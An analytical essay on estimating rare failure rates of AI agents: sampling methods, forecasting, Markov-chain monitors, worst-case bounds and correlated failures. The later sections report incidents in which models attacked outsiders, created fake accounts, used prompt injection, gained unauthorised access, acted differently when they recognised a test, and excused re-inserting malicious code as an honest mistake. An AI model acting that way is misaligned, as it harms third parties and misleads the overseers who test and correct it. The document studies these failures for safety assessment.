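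Producing a single token with a tiny language model is very different from making a wrong payment. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a complete harmful answer from language models that people actually use. They first showed that testing each request only once misses many requests that can produce harmful answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts per request.

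To avoid needing 10,000 attempts, the researchers alter the language model's activations to make it more willing to give harmful answers. A grader marks the harmful answers from this altered version, and the researchers weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to give it. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most deployers don't have, and the grader's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

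### Forecasting the worst case at deployment scale

Even a perfect estimate for each test request doesn't show how an agent will respond to requests that nobody tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this from the worst requests in a small sample. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each of the ten highest probabilities, *p*, to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such requests are, and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

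For example, suppose that 1 in 100 test requests has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has a *p* of at least 0.1%. −ln *p* then falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Because the line is straight, −ln *p* is multiplied by 0.75 again each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

| Number of requests | −ln *p* for the worst request | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
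|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings for this kind of forecast. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a behaviour needs attention, but the invoice vendor's claim of 1 in 10,000 also differs by a factor of ten from the 1 in 1,000 that its test supported.

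The forecast also assumes that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that the line stays straight beyond the last measured point. An invoice agent tested in spring might meet a new kind of fraud in autumn, which a line fitted to the spring data would not predict. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that a forecast fitted to ten points is sensitive to which requests were sampled.

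Most of the earlier tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer, which took too much computation to measure. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was an easier test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large and the random split could put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

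The newest work aims to find examples of rare behaviour as well as estimate its probability, so that developers can see what a failure would look like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic transcripts that show a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which samples the original language model until the behaviour appears and then trains a copy on those examples. That baseline is little help when a failure is too rare to appear in the samples.

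Angell and colleagues tested their weighting only on single answers from language models that don't reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend it to long conversations, by multiplying the probability ratios of successive answers and simulating the user's replies, but they haven't tested this extension. Applying it to an invoice agent's 20 actions would also require a realistic simulation of the email system, the supplier records and the bank.

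## Failure rates calculated from a mathematical description of the agent

A developer who can't run enough tests to observe a rare failure can calculate how likely it is from a mathematical description of the agent. Nuclear analysts build similar descriptions of plants from the long service records of pumps and valves. An AI agent has no comparable parts, so researchers work from recordings of what the agent did.

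The calculated failure probability is conditional on the risk model M and is written P(failure | M). More recordings improve the estimates of M's inputs, which reduces parameter uncertainty. But if M has the wrong form, more recordings make the calculated figure more precise without bringing it closer to the agent's true failure rate.

### From recordings to a Markov chain

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that watches an agent and uses a mathematical description of it to calculate the chance that it will stay safe, given its current situation. The monitor intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

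ProbGuard's main example is a household robot that turns on the stove to make dinner and then gets another task, such as fetching a package from the porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. For each moment of a run, ProbGuard records only whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the permitted time has run out. Each combination of these three true-or-false facts is a state, so there are at most eight states, and the designers remove any that make no sense. In the unsafe state, the stove is on, the robot is out of the kitchen, and the permitted time has run out.

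ProbGuard then counts how often one state followed another in the recorded runs, for each pair of states. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times. The estimated probability of that change is 31/184, or 16.85%.

Some possible changes never appear in the recordings. To avoid treating them as impossible, ProbGuard can add 1 to the count of every change that the designers consider possible. If a state has three possible successors, a change that never occurred in 184 observations gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. This is sensible for a monitor, but it would hide a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, which is about 50 times smaller.

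The states and the probabilities of moving between them form a Markov chain, which means that the probability of each move depends only on the agent's current state and not on how the agent got there.

A small chain for the invoice agent shows how to calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose the only recorded fact about an unpaid invoice is whether its bank details match the supplier's record.

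| Current state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Details match | Right account paid | 98% |
| Details match | Details don't match | 2% |
| Details don't match | Details match again, after a correction | 95% |
| Details don't match | Wrong account paid | 5% |

Let *a* be the chance of an eventual wrong payment when the details match, and *b* the chance when they don't. Each is the sum of what can happen next:

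*a* = 0.02 × *b*

*b* = 0.95 × *a* + 0.05

Solving the two equations gives *b* ≈ 5.1% and *a* ≈ 0.10%, so an invoice that starts with matching details has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a wrong payment. Real chains have more states, but the method is the same.

In this case the vendor could have got the same answer by counting. In 3,000 recorded invoices the agent would meet about 60 mismatches and make about 3 wrong payments, which is also 0.1%, and the chain would be no more precise. The chain becomes useful when the vendor can gather extra evidence about the risky state. If the vendor starts 600 runs with mismatched details, it observes that state about as often as it would in 30,000 ordinary invoices. This only works if the Markov assumption holds, meaning that an agent that starts with mismatched details behaves like one that comes across them halfway through a job.

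### What the guarantee covers

ProbGuard's calculation comes with a statistical guarantee. If *P* is the true chain's probability of staying safe and *P̂* is the calculated one, then with enough recorded runs

Pr(|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

In words, the calculated probability is within ε of the true chain's probability, with confidence 1 − δ. Wang and colleagues set ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, meaning within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. They calculate that this takes 185 to 1,016 runs for their driving scenarios and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks, where they use a stronger form of the guarantee.

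The stronger form is impractical for driving because the car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps. In such a chain, a small error in the probability of a rare change could become 10 million to 100 million times larger in the final answer. For driving, Wang and colleagues therefore use plain counts, under which any unrecorded change has a probability of zero.

An ε of 10 percentage points is much too wide for most claims about agents, because a calculated failure probability of 2% would be compatible with a true probability as high as 12%. The 185 runs match a standard formula, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which gives about 184 million runs for an ε of 1 in 10,000. Methods designed for rare failures need far fewer runs. By the rule of three, about 30,000 runs without a failure are enough to support a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

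The guarantee compares the calculated chain with a true chain over the same states, so it assumes that one exists. The stove example gives some reason to doubt this. A robot that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, because the facts record only whether the time is up. The second robot is much closer to breaking the rule, but the chain gives both the same chance of breaking it.

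Designers can fix that problem. For traffic rules with a deadline, Wang and colleagues add a countdown and treat each number of remaining steps as a separate state. But they acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts. Each added fact can also double the number of states, which leaves fewer observations of each state.

### A useful alarm from 30 runs

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in a simulator on Apollo, an automated driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. They used 30 recorded runs per scenario because they wanted to know whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data. They say certification would need many more runs.

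In all seven scenarios, ProbGuard warned before the car broke a traffic law or crashed. How early it warned depended on the threshold.

| ProbGuard intervenes if the chance of staying safe is below | Average warning time, lowest and highest scenario | False-alarm rate on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

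The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, is unimpressive because at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the 30% threshold it raised no false alarms, but the average warning time was less than a second in three of the seven scenarios.

The household robot did run on a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, it behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. When ProbGuard responded to a predicted violation by adding a warning to the robot's instructions, the robot behaved unsafely in 14.07% of cases and completed 47.74% of its tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the robot instead, it behaved unsafely in 2.60% of cases but completed only 10.42% of its tasks.

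These are good results for an alarm, but they are weak evidence that the calculated probabilities are correct. An alarm works if dangerous situations get worse scores than safe ones, even if every score is too high or too low, whereas a failure-rate claim needs the number itself to be right. Wang and colleagues call their probabilities well calibrated and give examples such as a left turn where the calculated collision risk rises from 47% to 57% when another vehicle with priority is ahead. The increase is plausible, but to show calibration they would have to compare such figures with how often the car then crashed.

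Adding a monitor also changes the agent behaviour that the chain describes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour. In one, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A chain built from runs without a monitor may include few or none of those routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty, so both percentages could change a good deal with further studies.

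### One state, two situations

The most serious errors come from a state that combines situations with different risks. Suppose the invoice vendor records that a supplier's bank details have changed, but not how the change arrived. The agent pays the wrong bank account 1% of the time when the change comes through the supplier's password-protected account, and 21% of the time when it comes by email, where fraud is more common.

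In the vendor's test runs, 95% of the changes came through supplier accounts. The estimated risk for the combined state is therefore

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%

This is correct for the vendor's tests. But suppose that at the deployer's company half of the changes arrive by email. The true risk there is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 21% = 11%

More test data from the same source would not reveal the problem.

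| Recorded changes of bank details | Wrong payments | Estimated risk | 95% interval | True risk at the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 1.9% to 2.1% | 11% |

The larger sample is arguably worse for the deployer, because its narrower interval makes the wrong figure look more reliable. ProbGuard's guarantee would hold in both rows for a suitable ε, since it applies only to the chain that describes the vendor's tests.

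If the vendor recorded how each change arrived, the chain would have separate states with risks of 1% and 21%. The deployer could then combine them in its own proportions and get 11%. But the vendor would first have to realise that the distinction matters.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues for learning a probability distribution over situations instead of describing the surroundings with explicit rules. Developers would sample from this distribution and prove that the failure rate is below a chosen threshold. They would not have to choose a few true-or-false facts to describe the surroundings. This would not help the invoice vendor much, because a distribution learned from the vendor's records would also contain 95% account changes and 5% emails. The paper also warns that simulated testing can underestimate risk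 when the simulated system or surroundings differ from the real ones.

### Testing whether the chain fits

A vendor can at least check whether a Markov chain fits its own recordings. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that groups similar steps into states, estimates the probabilities of moving between them, and then runs two checks of the fit.

One check is whether the last two states predict the next one better than the current state alone, after a penalty for the extra complexity. If they do, the simple chain is wrong because it ignores history that affects what the agent does next. The other check compares how quickly runs should succeed according to the chain with how quickly they did. If either check fails, the vendor should split up the recordings before pooling the counts.

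In a test on seven sets of controlled recordings, the researchers built each chain from half the runs and compared it with the other half. All seven chains passed. Their predictions of the share of runs that would have succeeded by a given step were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish an agent that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time, but not to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The researchers left testing on recordings from widely used agent benchmarks for later work.

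Both checks could miss the invoice vendor's mistake. If each run includes only one change of bank details, and nothing recorded earlier distinguishes emails from account changes, the history adds no information. The held-back half of the runs would have the same 95% to 5% mix, so the 2% figure would fit it well.

Another approach allows for conditions that nobody recorded. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, use a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states nobody observes directly. They assume that a long session with a language model moves between a few hidden conditions, each with its own success rates, and infer these from the sequence of successes and failures. A cluster of failures then suggests that the session is in a condition with low success rates, perhaps because an early mistake is still in the conversation.

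Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues tried this with language models from Anthropic and OpenAI on four sets of tasks, and concluded that ignoring the order of successes and failures may make reliability estimates overconfident. The method can therefore correct an interval that is too narrow. It is less useful for predicting what will happen at a new company, because the hidden conditions have no fixed meaning. They also assume that the mix of task types stays fixed, and a change in that mix misled the invoice vendor.

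### Bounds that don't assume independence

An assessor who doesn't know how failures are related can calculate the worst case instead. Solko-Breslin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, do this for agents that handle sensitive data. Their method starts with the probability of each separate fact, such as a file being sensitive. It then considers every way those facts could occur together and finds the one that makes a policy violation most likely.

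The two messages have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being sensitive. In the worst case, they are never both sensitive, so the chance that at least one is sensitive is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, compared with 0.59 if they are independent.

In a longer example, an agent handles two files. The first has a 90% chance of being sensitive, so the agent runs it through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time. The agent then combines the tool's output with the second file, which has a 20% chance of being sensitive, and sends everything to an outside company.

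| Step | If independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted file is still sensitive | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 10%, if the tool fails only on sensitive files |
| Combined file is sensitive | 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2% | 10% + 20% = 30% |

A company that blocks any message with a leak probability of 30% or more would block this one under the worst-case calculation but send it under the other.

The exact calculation becomes impractical because each added fact doubles the number of combinations, and 20 facts have about a million. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem that involves only single facts and pairs of facts, and they prove that its answer is never below the true worst case. On two sets of recorded agent runs, the method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average and blocked every action whose worst-case risk was above the limit. However, they generated the input probabilities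 at random, so the tests don't show that the method prevents leaks in practice.

The bounds don't assume independence, but they still depend on the model's other assumptions. One is that attackers can't change the tools' error rates. Suppose a redaction tool misses 1% of account numbers in ordinary documents. An attacker who gets the agent to spell the numbers out in words might get nearly all of them past the tool, and a bound calculated from the 1% would then be far too low. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this assumption could be justified if the tools only receive trusted inputs or can withstand the attacker's changes, but they don't test it.

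Someone also has to describe in advance what each tool does to the data. For example, the description might state that a copy of a sensitive file is also sensitive and that a newly created empty file is not. This is manageable for a short list of commands, but many agents write and run their own programs, which nobody can describe in advance.

The worst-case bound can also be too pessimistic to use. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the upper bound on the chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, compared with about 63% if the files are independent. A monitor with any reasonable limit would block the message. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can approach 100% in long runs, although assessors can tighten them by adding known relationships between the facts.

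### When one failure is enough, and when all must fail

The importance of the independence assumption depends on what has to go wrong. Suppose an invoice passes through two checks, and each makes a mistake 1% of the time.

| What causes the harm | Probability if independent | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in either check | 1.99% | 2% |
| A mistake in both checks | 0.01% | 1% |

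Assuming that the two checks fail independently barely changes the result if a mistake in either is enough to cause harm, but if both have to fail, the true probability could be 100 times the calculated one. Common-cause failures are so important in nuclear plants for the same reason. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on one file. If the tool misses 1% of sensitive items, assuming independence gives 0.01% for two passes, but the tool will miss the same items again, so the true figure is still 1%.

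The invoice vendor's calculated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 relies on a second check to catch nine in ten of the agent's errors. Without an argument about how the agent's errors and the check's misses are related, the vendor can guarantee only that the rate is no higher than the agent's own 1 in 1,000, because the agent's errors could all be of the kind that the check misses.

The vendor could avoid the assumption by measuring how many of the agent's own errors the check misses. At 1 error per 1,000 invoices, collecting 50 errors would take about 50,000 invoices, which is more than the 30,000 error-free invoices that would support the claim directly. Planting errors would require fewer invoices, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

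A state that combines two situations can create this kind of dependence too. Suppose an agent reviews the same changed bank details three times, and the money is lost only if all three reviews fail. A chain with a single 2% state gives 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If each review misses 1% of problems with account changes and 21% with emails, in the 95% to 5% mix of the vendor's tests, the true figure is

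0.95 × 0.01³ + 0.05 × 0.21³ ≈ 0.00046

or about 460 in a million. That is 58 times higher, even though 2% is the correct average for a single review.

### Chaining guarantees

Engineers can also divide an agent's safety into parts, establish a probability for each, and combine the probabilities. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks that work at different times.

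Their example is a care-home robot told to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. Before the robot moves, the user layer checks its plan against the instructions and the home's rules. The operational layer then uses sensors to check whether current conditions allow the robot to act. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a medical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a badly lit corridor. The functional layer controls the robot's movements and stops it if a resident steps into its path.

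Each layer's guarantee, after the first, depends on the previous layer's guarantee. The operational layer is guaranteed to keep the robot within approved conditions if the user layer has passed only permitted plans. The functional layer is guaranteed to avoid collisions if the robot is within those conditions. Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are necessary, because the information for the three checks becomes available at different times.

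They illustrate the calculation with assumed probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees.

| What the assessor knows or assumes | Calculation | Chance that all three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three probabilities | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | at least 77% |
| The layers are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 78.7% |
| How well each layer works when the earlier ones have worked | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 85.7% |

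The figure in the top row requires no assumption about how failures are related. It is 100% minus the sum of the three failure probabilities (5%, 10% and 8%). The figure that assumes independent failures is only slightly higher, because a failure in any one layer makes the robot unsafe.

The calculation in the bottom row is exact if its inputs are right, and Bensalem and colleagues regard it as the natural target. They suggest that a good user layer makes the later layers' work easier, for instance by removing plans that would lead to difficult situations. But if the operational layer works 90% of the time overall and 94% of the time when the user layer has worked, as they assume, then it works only about 14% of the time when the user layer has failed. Part of the improvement over the figure that assumes independence therefore comes from both layers failing in the same runs. This raises the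 overall figure because two failures in one run count as a single unsafe run, but the operational layer would be a poor backup for the user layer.

A strong layer can't make up for a weak one. If faulty sensors reduced the operational layer to 0.75, the guaranteed minimum would fall from 77% to 62%. Improving the other two layers to 0.99 would then raise it only to 73%.

Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas as a "certification target rather than deployable certificates", mainly because nobody yet knows how to estimate the inputs properly. Standard methods assume independent trials under constant conditions, but each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps. Each layer's estimate also has a margin of error, and the combined margin grows with every layer. If several layers use the same language model, one weakness can affect them all. Using different language models helps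 only partly, because their training data overlap.

They also leave open what happens to a guarantee when its assumption is only slightly wrong. Under the usual rules, any violation of the assumption cancels the guarantee. They would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the violation, but this requires measuring how much two plans differ in meaning, and no such measure exists for the plans that language models write.

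The proposal covers one agent at a time. If the robot took requests from a scheduling agent, the design would need an extra layer to trace each request back to a person authorized to make it. Whenever the developer replaces the language model, the three layers can stay, but someone has to re-estimate all their probabilities from new runs.

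## Which assumptions fail for language-model agents

A failure rate for a reactor, a medical device or an automated vehicle depends on assumptions about the system and its surroundings. Most of these assumptions are less likely to hold for AI agents.

| | Reactors | Medical devices | Automated vehicles | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is failure clearly defined? | Yes, as core damage in most designs | Usually, as an injury or a wrong diagnosis | Yes, as a crash or an injury | Often not |
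| Does the system stay the same? | Mostly, for years | Mostly, and regulators review major changes | The car does, but its software changes often | No, versions, prompts, tools and memory all change |
| Are operating conditions known? | Yes, apart from extreme events | Fairly well | Well, on mapped streets | Poorly, and the agent may act differently in tests |
| Are failures independent? | Not in a flood or an earthquake | Not if software is at fault | Mostly, but cars share software | Often not, because copies share a language model |
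| Does anyone try to cause them? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, routinely |

Some of these assumptions also fail for reactors and medical devices. One flood can disable every generator at a plant, and all Therac-25 radiation therapy machines shared the same software faults. But people assessing reactors and medical devices usually have a clearly defined failure event and a machine that stays the same for months or years.

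### What counts as a failure

Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear or aerospace system might fail, but that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended environments. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, similarly says that most AI applications have no full specification of what they should do, which makes it very hard to list their hazards. For example, an agent told to "sort out the overdue invoices" could take out a loan to pay them, a failure that probably nobody wrote a test for.

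An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows how much the definition matters. UK AISI was testing how well language models can attack computer networks by having agents try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Some of the agents had acted against real people and organisations.

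The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic language model available only to selected users. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. The maintainer never approved the change, and UK AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

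The same tests can give different failure rates, depending on which models and actions are counted. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI ran seven language models a total of 122 times and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs (8%). For Mythos 5 alone, the rate was 9 of 43 runs (21%). Some of the instructions were faulty, because the intended solution required a network that they put off limits. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network anyway. That broke the rules as written but was what the task's designers intended, so testers could reasonably disagree about whether to count it as a failure.

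### New versions, prompts and memory

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other language models would do the same. Each scenario gave the agent a cybersecurity task and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Language model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
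|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The rate fell by a factor of 200 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but it rose with each new OpenAI version. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet here its rate is more than four times as high. (GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of these runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.) An update can therefore make one kind of failure rarer and another more common, so a deployer can't estimate the new rates by multiplying all the old ones by the same factor. The change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 was also uneven, since Anthropic describes the results of its standard safety tests as mixed.

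Failure rates on tasks closer to office work also change from model to model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports how often models failed a test of destructive actions in live production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 8.2% and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8%. The average, about 11%, doesn't describe any of the three. Nuclear regulators and critics of nuclear power disagree about whether old reactors are similar enough to new ones to predict accidents in the new ones. The same problem arises for agents every few months, with each new model.

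A deployer may not know which language model is handling a task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, passes queries on some sensitive topics to the older Claude Opus 4.8, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. In July some users thought Fable 5 had become less capable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) writes that the model was unchanged, but a classifier (a program that sorts requests) was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

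paddo also reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack was on the fallback model. If so, the overall rate depends heavily on how often the switch happens. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time against the fallback and never against the main model. A deployer whose work triggers the switch in 5% of sessions would have an average success rate of 0.5%, and one whose work triggers it in half of them would have 5%.

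An agent's memory can change its behaviour too. Long tasks produce more text than a language model can handle at once, so agents periodically replace their records with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary and restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted the malicious code. When up to 16 edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%, with an exact 95% interval of about 3% to 31%). The language model and the task were the same throughout, so the difference came from a few lines of text. Prompts can also change behaviour. GPT-6 Astra went out of scope far less often when UK AISI's instructions ruled out internet access.

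### When the agent takes a situation for a test

A failure rate measured in tests applies to real work only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Unlike a pump, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently.

An agent's beliefs about whether its situation is real can bias the measured failure rate in either direction. An agent that recognises a safety test may behave better than usual, which makes the rate too low. One that mistakes real people for part of a simulation may do things it otherwise wouldn't, which makes the rate too high as an estimate for ordinary work. Mythos 5 called the people it attacked "personas" and often said they were simulated. One of its reasons was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but any human programmer who uses such an assistant might have one.

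Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of "motivated reasoning" because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the agent carry on. This pattern is fairly strong evidence that the agent wasn't just making careless mistakes. They suggest that training favoured finishing the task, but they have less evidence for this because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

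When asked directly about the attack after about four edits to its summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Six of the seven language models in this experiment showed such a gap between their answers and their actions. A developer who tested these agents only by asking questions could therefore report a failure rate near zero for an agent that nearly always attacks.

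The low rates of the newer Claude models are harder to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of the 100-scenario runs, while the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Test recognition may have contributed too. It probably did little to lower the 60% rate for Mythos 5, but the true rate for Mythos 5.1 could be well above 0.3%.

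The size of this bias depends on how often the agent recognises the test. In the simplest case, an agent never misbehaves in a recognised test, and the tests it recognises are otherwise like the rest. Then

true rate = measured rate / (1 − share of tests recognised)

| Share of tests recognised | True rate if tests show 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10% |
| 43% | 0.18% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes the 43% figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. It is the share of audit transcripts in which a judge, using readings of the model's internal activity, concluded that awareness of a test had affected the model's behavior. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report the direction or size of the effect, both of which are needed to correct a failure rate for it.

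Counting only the suspicions a model writes down can miss test awareness. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in tests, Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this in its reasoning. The 2% for Mythos 5 is therefore best read as a minimum. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its assessment that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

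Tests can also differ from real work in what they allow the agent to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The 9 failures in 43 runs give an exact 95% interval of about 10% to 36% for the failure rate, but only under those conditions. Customers who use Fable 5 with its safeguards on should expect a different rate.

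GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 0% in the 100 scenarios, but their stated reasons for holding back differed. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as a blocked connection, while Opus 5.5's mostly mentioned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A deployer whose systems put fewer obstacles in the way should therefore trust GPT-5.5's 0% rate less.

### One cause, many copies

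A deployer can't tell from an average failure rate how many failures could happen on the same day. Suppose the invoice company pays 800 invoices a day, 250 working days a year, and the agent's true average failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

| How wrong payments happen | Average per year | In most years | Worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20 | about 12 to 29 | 1 or 2 |
| A quarter of one day's payments go wrong, once in 10 years | 20 | 0 | 200 |
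| All of one day's payments go wrong, once in 40 years | 20 | 0 | 800 |

The company could easily absorb two wrong payments in a day, but 800 might bankrupt it. A short test won't distinguish these cases. If the vendor runs 30,000 test invoices in a week, a cause that occurs once in 10 years has about a 1 in 500 chance of turning up, and running more invoices that week would not raise that chance.

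The problem grows with the number of customers. If 1,000 such companies use the same agent and the errors are independent, together they make about 80 wrong payments a day, and rarely more than 100. A bad update that makes a quarter of all payments wrong would cause 200,000 wrong payments in a day. An insurer covering all 1,000 companies would get no protection from spreading its risk, because they would all claim at once.

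The 2026 incidents show this kind of clustering. Faulty instructions were a common cause of the seven violations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the agents had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Counting these cases as four independent failures would overstate how much evidence they provide about other workplaces.

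Agents bought from two different developers may still make the same mistake. In the replays of the UK incident, language models from both Anthropic and OpenAI continued the attack, and all the models tested gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. But each started from a summary of Mythos 5's work, with the plan already under way, so they would probably make the same mistake less often if they worked independently from the start.

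### Attackers who try again

Chance doesn't aim at a system's weak points, but a fraudster does. Suppose a forged invoice gets past the agent 1% of the time. If a fraudster sends 100 of them and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The attempts are seldom independent. For Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, the formula would predict at least one success in about 67% of scenarios, about twice the actual share, probably because some scenarios were much easier than others. The formula therefore overestimates the risk for a deployer that resembles the hard scenarios and underestimates it for one that resembles the easy scenarios, which is the kind of deployer a fraudster would look for.

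Attackers also learn from failure. Suppose the fraudster's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt. The fraudster then needs 29 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, instead of the 69 needed at a constant 1%. After 100 attempts, that chance is 99.8%. Mythos 5 adapted in this way during the UK incident. XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer objected to the malicious code, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake and appeared to fix it while trying to add the code again. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. An invoice agent may therefore face attacks from other agents, which can easily retry.

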